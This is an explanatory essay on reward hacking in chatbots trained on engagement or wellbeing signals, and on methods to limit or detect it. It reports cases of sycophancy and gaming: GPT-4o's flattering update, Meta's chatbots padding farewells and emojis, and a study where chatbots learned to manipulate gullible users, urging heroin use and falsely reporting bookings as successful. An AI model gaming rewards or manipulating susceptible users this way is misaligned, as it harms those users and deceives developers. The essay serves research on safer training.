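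*CharacterFlywheel*, which describes a different Meta product, reports similar faults in models that predict a thumbs up. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They often waited for the final answer rather than giving one to an early clarifying question, so the models favored long answers over questions. Rewarding a chatbot for users' reactions therefore seems likely to discourage it from asking questions, whichever button users press. This is a serious defect in a wellbeing reward, because a chatbot can't help someone much without learning about their situation.

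### Small steps with fresh data

*CharacterFlywheel* covers chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use them more, and measured both how regularly people used them (engagement breadth) and how much each user used them (engagement depth). The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies.

Between January 2024 and April 2025 the developers built 15 versions of the model. In each cycle they collected conversations with the current version, had annotators compare new replies, retrained the reward models, and trained the next version. They describe this as climbing a hill whose shape they could estimate only near where they stood. Each step had to be large enough to make progress but small enough that the estimate stayed reliable.

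The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to November 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the next batch of live chats, from late December, only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding that batch to its training data raised the figure to 67%. Depth was also 10.6% higher in a live test when the developers trained the same model on messages from users of the latest version instead of older messages.

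Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Not all of the gains came from training, because versions 9 and 10 also introduced image generation, which increased breadth by itself.

Version 12 failed. On messages from the public, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On messages from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot also began using far more emojis. The developers concluded that training had fitted the chatbot to the reward model's errors on public messages.

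They then adopted a rule that a new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and they treat a large difference between the two sets of messages as a warning. The rule works like early stopping, except that it limits the gain in score instead of the distance moved. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gain of about 0.4 points, and version 12 had gained about 0.9.

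The three later versions followed the rule, and engagement rose again. But the threshold is based on a single failure, and after version 12 the developers also changed their annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis. It is therefore unclear how much the cap on the win rate contributed to the recovery.

Eight small gains of 0.4 points each would still total 3.2, enough for a 96% win rate over the starting version if the scores stayed comparable. Training included a KL penalty, but its reference policy was a moving average of earlier checkpoints, so the penalty slowed change without keeping the chatbot close to its original behavior.

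Fresh data corrects the reward model's errors in predicting engagement, but it can't show that engagement is the wrong goal. The developers noticed the problem with version 12 because people used it less. If a version had made lonely users dependent, those users would have used it more, and it would have passed the test. The same procedure could serve users much better if developers measured their wellbeing at a follow-up instead of their engagement.

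A side experiment by the developers gives a separate reason to limit how far a policy moves. They removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the reward. The policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The developers attribute this to the policy copying and exaggerating the style of earlier turns in the conversations. Correcting the score would not stop this kind of drift, but a KL penalty would at least slow it.

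### When the live test approves a bad update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning eager to please the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI gives no results from training with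 and without the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

The lonely user's case shows how a small change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward gives the plain reply 0, the attentive reply 1 and the flattering reply −1, while users' ratings give them 0, 1 and 2. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the attentive reply's total is always 1 and the flattering reply's is 3w − 1. A policy that fully maximizes the total therefore switches from always giving the attentive reply to always giving the flattering one as w rises past two thirds.

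A KL penalty makes this jump smaller. At β = 0.5, moving w from 0.6 to 0.7 raises flattery from 1.7% to 3.1% and lowers the true effect from 0.66 to 0.58. A limit on optimization can therefore protect users when a developer sets the weights slightly wrong, which seems easy to do with several rewards. OpenAI doesn't disclose how strongly it optimized GPT-4o's rewards or whether it used a penalty, so it is unknown whether a limit would have helped.

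OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the positive numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The live test missed the problem partly because it relied on the same kind of signal as the new reward. Meta's test of hearts had the same weakness, and Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading conversations and counting phrases.

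In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would take a longer period into account, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that does them no good.

### Harm to a few susceptible users

In 2024, before the GPT-4o episode, researchers trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user discussed problems such as substance abuse with a chatbot therapist. In another, a booking assistant used a tool that always failed. A language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad, trained the chatbot on these labels, and repeated the process.

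The chatbots reliably learned harmful behavior when simulated users would reward it. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to take heroin, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating the others normally. It harmed the gullible users almost as often as when everyone was gullible. An average over all users would hide this harm, just as an average KL divergence can hide a large change in how the chatbot treats a few people.

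Choosing the top sixteenth resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/16. But each round started from the previous round's result, so three rounds could multiply the reference policy's harm by up to 16³, or 4,096.

Using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data did not solve the problem. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned the harmful behavior, apparently by extrapolating from mildly bad conversations that got higher ratings than good ones. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips. Mixing in ordinary training data on harmlessness rarely helped much, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little change.

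A language model simulated the gullible users, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward manipulation. It does suggest that a chatbot can learn to manipulate even when only a small share of users reward it, provided the chatbot can recognize those users from what they write. People who have nobody else to talk to might well reveal that in their first message.

### Rewards that chatbots gamed, and some that held up

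The method used to judge replies and set the reward matters a lot in emotional conversation. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of judge while training a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot to sound human and show empathy.

Zhang and colleagues first had general-purpose models judge whether language sounded human by asking them whether a person or a machine had written a sentence. The judges' score kept rising while the policy produced increasingly strange text. When the researchers tested three leading models on this task, the models were only 42% to 51% accurate.

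The researchers then trained two judges of their own, one that was given only the reply and one that was also given the conversation before it. Both were right about 90% of the time on ordinary test examples. On difficult examples collected from earlier gaming, the judge without context scored 91% and the judge with context only 31%. In training, the policy severely gamed the judge without context by writing natural-sounding sentences that didn't follow from the conversation. The researchers could use only the judge with context, although a developer going by the test scores would naturally have chosen the other.

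The results for empathy also show that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. A conventional reward model, which gives each reply a single number, picked the better of two replies in 98% of test cases. But after the policy had trained on about 3,000 samples, its replies grew toward the maximum length allowed, because longer replies scored higher. The better replies in the training data had usually been longer.

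Zhang and colleagues delayed this gaming to about 4,000 samples by basing the reward on the probability that a reply beats a fixed reference answer, rather than on the reply's raw score. Replacing that probability with a win or loss delayed gaming further. The most stable judge was a language model that reasons about what the user needs before comparing the two replies. With this judge, the reward grew steadily and the policy's replies did not become extremely long.

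A win-or-lose reward limits optimization in a way that resembles quantilization. Suppose the reference answer for the lonely user is the plain reply, and both the attentive and the flattering replies beat it. Both then earn 1, no matter how much higher the flattering reply's original score is. As β approaches zero, the KL-penalized policy drops the plain reply and keeps the other two in their original proportions, giving the attentive reply 97% of the time and the flattering one 3%. This policy is the quantilizer with q = 0.3, and its true effect is 0.80. With the original scores, the same training would lead the policy to always give the flattering reply.

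The protection disappears if the reference answer is so good that only an exploit beats it. It also depends on the KL penalty, which keeps the winning replies in their original proportions. Zhang and colleagues report a KL setting for training their judge but not for training the chatbot, so it is unclear how much a penalty contributed to the stable run.

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Listening to the Echo* that rubrics written by experts can fail too, because a chatbot can score perfectly by repeating phrases such as "That must be really hard" while the user loses interest. They instead have a simulated user respond to each of four candidate replies. A language model then ranks the replies based on those reactions and writes criticism for the chatbot to learn from.

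GPT-4o played the user in tests of three small models on 100 user profiles, then rated from 1 to 5 how much the user's mood had improved. This rubric appears twice in the table, once with each reply scored separately and once with replies compared within a group.

| Model | Before training | Rubric, separate scores | Rubric, comparison | Simulated reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
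| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 1.62 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.03 | 2.05 |

Training on separate rubric scores left all three models worse at improving the simulated user's mood than they were without it. Switching to comparisons reversed the decline and accounted for most of the recovery, while simulated reactions added at most 0.06 points. When Ye and colleagues replaced the reactions with the rubric but kept the rest of their method, Qwen 2.5's mood score was 1.28, slightly higher than with the reactions.

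The reactions may have helped in other ways, since ratings for sounding human and for safety were higher with them. Human judges compared 50 conversations and preferred the full method in 23 and the version without reactions in 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that simulated reactions make a better reward than a rubric is therefore weak, at least for mood.

This training also used a KL penalty, but an extremely weak one (β = 0.0005). Under the formula for the ideal policy, a lead of 0.01 points would multiply a reply's odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million. The training stopped long before reaching that policy, after fewer than 150 steps, and a separate penalty discouraged overly long replies. The drop in mood under separate rubric scores therefore happened early in training. Ye and colleagues did not vary β, so we can't tell from their results whether a stronger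 penalty would have prevented the drop.

### The limits developers used

None of these projects compared several strengths of KL penalty on the same reward, which would be the most direct test of whether the penalty protects users. They also didn't measure how real users were doing weeks later.

| Reward | Limit or safeguard | Gaming or decline | Was true wellbeing measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users of Meta's chatbot | KL penalty, best-of-4 and a low weight on hearts | More farewells and fewer questions at both weights, repeated farewells at the higher one | No |
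| Annotators' choice of the more engaging reply, for Meta's characters | KL penalty with a moving reference, fresh data, later a cap on the win rate | One of eight releases scored high but lowered depth of engagement | No |
| Thumbs ratings added to GPT-4o's other rewards | A primary reward that restrained sycophancy, with no KL penalty disclosed | Flattery and validation of anger and doubts | No |
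| Ratings from simulated users (2024) | Vetoes and added harmlessness data | Lies and dangerous advice, aimed at gullible users | No |
| Empathy as a single number | Reference answers and win-or-lose rewards in some runs | Very long replies, later in the runs with these safeguards | No |
| Empathy judged by a model that reasons first | Win-or-lose reward against a reference answer | No runaway length | No, only simulated conversations |
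| Expert rubric with separate scores | Very weak KL penalty, length penalty and short training | Simulated mood fell below its starting level | No, only simulated mood |
| Reactions of simulated users | Very weak KL penalty, length penalty and short training | No decline in simulated mood | No, only simulated mood |

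## Whether developers can tell how far to optimize

Every limit on a wellbeing reward has a setting that developers must choose: β for a KL penalty, a number of nats for a KL budget, a stopping time, q for a quantilizer, or n for best-of-n. A loose setting allows gaming of the reward, while a tight one gives up some of the benefit. With best-of-n, the lonely user benefits most at n = 5, where the true effect is 0.54. The effect falls to 0.40 at n = 10, and from n = 19 onward the chatbot does net harm.

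The formulas for a safe setting require either quantities that nobody has measured for wellbeing, such as the angle θ between score and true reward, or honest comparisons of true reward, which the data-dependent KL budget uses. A developer can instead try several settings and check the results. Some methods check against a trusted signal, a measure of true reward that is too slow or expensive to train on but good enough for occasional use. Other methods don't use a trusted signal and look for signs of gaming instead.

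### Finding the best n from a sample of true rewards

HedgeTune, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculates the best n from a single sample of replies drawn from the reference policy. The developer scores the replies and gets the true reward of each from a trusted source, such as a model too expensive for everyday use. The developer then converts each score to a percentile u, the share of reference replies that score lower.

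Best-of-n picks a reply below percentile u only if all n draws fall below it, which has probability u^n. The chosen reply therefore has density n u^(n−1). If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the average true reward is

R(n) = ∫ r(u) × n u^(n−1) du

and its slope is zero where

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune estimates this integral from the sample, solves for n numerically and rounds to a whole number. The factor 1 + n ln u changes sign at u = e^(−1/n), the 82nd percentile for n = 5. Raising n moves probability from replies below that point to replies above it, and at the best n the resulting gains and losses cancel. For the lonely user, plain replies fill the first 70 percentiles, attentive ones the next 29 and flattering ones the last. The slope is zero at n = 5.13, which rounds to 5.

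The same sample can be used for every n, but estimates for large n depend on only a few of its replies. At n = 5, a sample of 1,000 replies is as informative as 360 would be in an ordinary average, and at n = 50 it is only as informative as 40. The sample can also miss rare harms. A sample of 100 replies to the lonely user has a 37% chance of containing no flattery, and R(n) would then seem to keep rising however large n became. If the sample contained two flattering replies instead of one, the developer would choose n = 3 and lose only 0.06 of the true effect.

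The method assumes that R(n) has at most one turning point. The paper states this as a theorem for any bounded true reward, but some bounded rewards produce more than one. For example, suppose replies between the 70th and 99th percentiles have a true reward of 1, as do the top 0.001%, and all others have a true reward of 0. R(n) then rises to 0.88 near n = 10, falls to 0.01 at n = 1,000 and is almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n when r(u) rises and then falls only once, as it does for the lonely user. A developer should therefore plot R(n) over the whole range rather than accept the first solution.

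HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n replies and picks one at random, with odds that grow by a factor of e^λ for each extra point of score. At λ = 0 it is the reference policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which percentile and true reward have zero covariance among the selected replies. Best-of-Poisson, a third version, draws a random number of replies. When the scores are percentiles, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized policy, so a developer could estimate how strong a penalty should be before training.

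The researchers first tested the method on 60,000 replies to one prompt, using a proxy that they had made wrong only at the highest scores. Even when the errors affected just the top 5% of replies, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then trained small proxies on a gold reward model's judgments, and each method could reach the peak of the gold reward. When a proxy always disagreed with the gold reward, the best setting was λ = 0. Both tests used a policy with only 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers could always look up the true reward.

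### Softer selection in robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on robot control rather than language. A robot-control model proposed 75 movements, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator and ran 60 tasks ten times each. The table shows the percentage of runs that finished the task without a safety violation.

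| Simulator's error | No selection | Best of 75 | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8 | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 |

Softening added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the standard error of a difference is roughly 3 points, and chance could explain these gains. Each gain also comes from the best of four settings, and the best setting was different for each kind of error. A developer who didn't know which error the score had could not have chosen the right setting in advance.

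More selection also made results worse on some tasks, which the averages don't show. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, the rate of safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Similarly, a setting tuned on average conversations could be wrong for people in distress.

Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. In one set of saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements that passed this filter rose from 95 when there were five candidates to 161 when there were 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and catching them requires a check that doesn't share the simulator's errors.

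### Stopping when an evaluation falls

On platforms that train many models at once, *EvalStop* ends a run after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. The main test compared this rule with stopping at a fixed point in training and with stopping when the training loss, which the algorithm minimizes, levels off. A run is bad if its evaluation score peaks and then declines.

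| Stopping rule | Bad runs caught | Stopped runs that were bad (precision) | Healthy runs halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed progress | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Two falls in evaluation | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |

The fixed rule is even worse than the 64.5% figure makes it look. It stops every reinforcement learning run by design, so the healthy runs it let continue must have been the simpler training jobs.

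The researchers ran the test entirely in simulation, without training any models. A program generated the curves for each run from formulas. In bad runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In healthy runs, it rose to the end, apart from noise. A rule that looks for falling scores was bound to do well on such curves. The training loss did badly partly because the researchers assumed it levels off at the same stage in both kinds of run. They say the main missing validation is a replay of real training records.

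Noise would be the main difficulty with wellbeing. At the highest noise level in the simulation, the rule's precision fell to 81% and it caught 70% of bad runs. If wellbeing does not change during training and the measurements vary only by chance, any three consecutive measurements have a one-in-six chance of showing two falls, and a run with six measurements has a 52% chance of stopping for no reason.

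### Looking for unusual replies

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for gaming in the replies. Their reward model first compresses each reply into 128 or 256 numbers, and is trained to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. For each reply from the new policy, the researchers measure how far these numbers lie from the average for the reference policy's replies, relative to how much the reference replies vary in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance). If the numbers for the reference replies are roughly normally distributed, a chi-squared test gives the chance that a reference reply would lie that far from the average. They flag a reply when this chance is below 1% and track the share of flagged replies.

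This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as gaming began. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. On two sets of requests, both mainly about ordinary helpfulness, GPT-4 judged that the early-stopped model beat the original model more often than a KL-penalized one did, even though they had tuned the penalty by hand. The KL penalty did better in their other tests on requests that invite harmful answers. For one model, the KL-penalized policy won 38% of those comparisons and lost 30% against a policy trained with the new reward model and no penalty.

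To confirm that the flagged replies were gamed, the researchers asked GPT-4 to look for repetition, needless refusals and off-topic answers. A fluent, flattering reply has none of these faults. The method also measures distance from the reference policy, though differently from KL divergence, so it would probably miss flattery that the reference chatbot already used often, as would the caution method of Yu and colleagues.

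### Putting what a reward favors into words

A developer can also find out what a reward favors before training a policy on it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimize a chatbot's written instructions instead of its parameters. The chatbot answers a batch of messages under one set of instructions. A stronger language model then reads the replies and their rewards and proposes new instructions. The procedure keeps the instructions that get higher rewards. After many rounds, the best instructions describe in ordinary language how to get a high reward.

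In one of their three tests, the reward resembles a faulty wellbeing reward. Simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true, and notes on their earlier conversations show whether they trust AI uncritically. The reward favors sensible answers to skeptical users but agreement with trusting ones. Reinforcement learning taught a model to treat the two groups differently, though the model seldom explained why in its written reasoning. The strategy was usually explicit in the optimized instructions. Using a language model to delete the harmful instructions lowered the proxy reward, but it also reduced gaming and raised the true reward.

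If Meta had used this method on its heart reward, it might have found an instruction to say goodbye, which a developer could have noticed before any user did. But the developer could not have learned from the method how much weight to put on hearts. In two of the three tests, no instructions raised the reward as high as reinforcement learning did, so training may find tricks that don't appear in the instructions. The stronger models also seemed to avoid suggesting ways to game the reward until Biddulph and Carroll asked for them.

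Optimized instructions may not reveal habits that a chatbot already has. In an early version of one test, the model hardly ever criticized its own answers, whatever its instructions, so optimization did not favor instructions that discouraged self-criticism. Similarly, if the reference chatbot already flatters people, the optimized instructions might not call for flattery. Someone also has to recognize that an instruction is harmful, which can be hard because "be warm and reassuring" could describe a good counselor or a flatterer.

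### Clinicians' grades

For wellbeing, the fastest trusted signal is probably expert judgment of replies. OpenAI had clinicians grade answers in difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In a sample of 507, they found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new version scored 97% for compliance, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. The two comparisons use different baselines, so they don't show how closely the automated grader agrees with the clinicians.

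The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so many of their grades may be wrong. If they had guessed, marking half the answers undesirable, they would still have agreed 50% of the time. Suppose each answer has a correct grade, and each clinician gives it with probability a, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so a is between 82% and 87%.

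Such errors make checkpoints harder to tell apart. A developer with perfect graders would need about 900 answers per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of undesirable answers from 20% to 15%. With these clinicians as graders, the developer would need about 2,200 to 3,100. OpenAI's clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers across three areas of mental health, so grading a few checkpoints this way is expensive but possible.

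The larger uncertainty is whether responses that earn better grades improve users' lives. OpenAI evaluated the models' responses but did not report whether users of the new version became less dependent or less lonely. Clinicians can spot an answer that encourages someone to withdraw from friends, but judging from one conversation how a hundred acceptable answers will affect a person is much harder.

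### A month with a chatbot

Following people over time measures this directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

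With daily use held constant, people who used voice ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5. These differences are small, between about 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations of the starting scores. They are not pure effects of the random assignment, because the voice itself affected how long people talked.

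People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but they chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any of the conditions was good for people.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarizes this trial together with an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. It warns that averages may not show the effects of emotional use, because that use is concentrated in a small group, and that meaningful changes in wellbeing may take longer than a month to appear.

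*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closer to the choice a developer faces, because it compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user at five different strengths. In the first session, people found chatbots that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than chatbots that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate strength. After a month, emotional health did not differ between the two groups (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). A developer who set the strength by users' ratings would therefore have chosen the level that made people most attached, with no measurable gain in emotional health.

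### How many people each comparison takes

Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in wellbeing between two checkpoints. This is twice the benefit of personalization in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

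n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people per group

Comparing five checkpoints with the reference policy takes six groups, or about 9,400 people. Using a stricter test to account for the five comparisons raises the total to about 14,000. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take four times as many people.

Trials need far fewer people if they measure everyone's wellbeing at the start. In the steering experiment, roughly 720 people in each group completed the month. After adjusting for starting scores, the 95% interval extended about 0.05 standard deviations in each direction, compared with about 0.10 without the adjustment. Getting the same precision without adjusting would have taken about four times as many people. With the adjustment, a similar trial might detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with about 400 people per group.

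The delay is harder to reduce. A developer can't wait a month after every few hundred training steps to decide whether to continue, but can save checkpoints and test them all at the same time. Early stopping then means choosing among the saved checkpoints. The developer must still wait weeks for the results, and a change to the reference model or the reward could make them out of date.

The developer does not have to find the exact peak, because the lonely user does almost equally well at β = 2, 1.5 and 1. The trial mainly has to rule out settings like β = 0.5, where the chatbot does net harm. Large declines that affect most users are much easier to detect than small differences near the peak.

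Harm to a few people is hard to detect from average wellbeing. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a checkpoint lowered these users' wellbeing by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.00075 standard deviations. Detecting that drop in a general sample would take about 28 million people per group. A trial of just these users would need 63 per group, but the developer would have to identify them from their conversations and assign some of them to a version that might harm them. Clinicians can grade a checkpoint's replies to written test conversations before any of these users try it.
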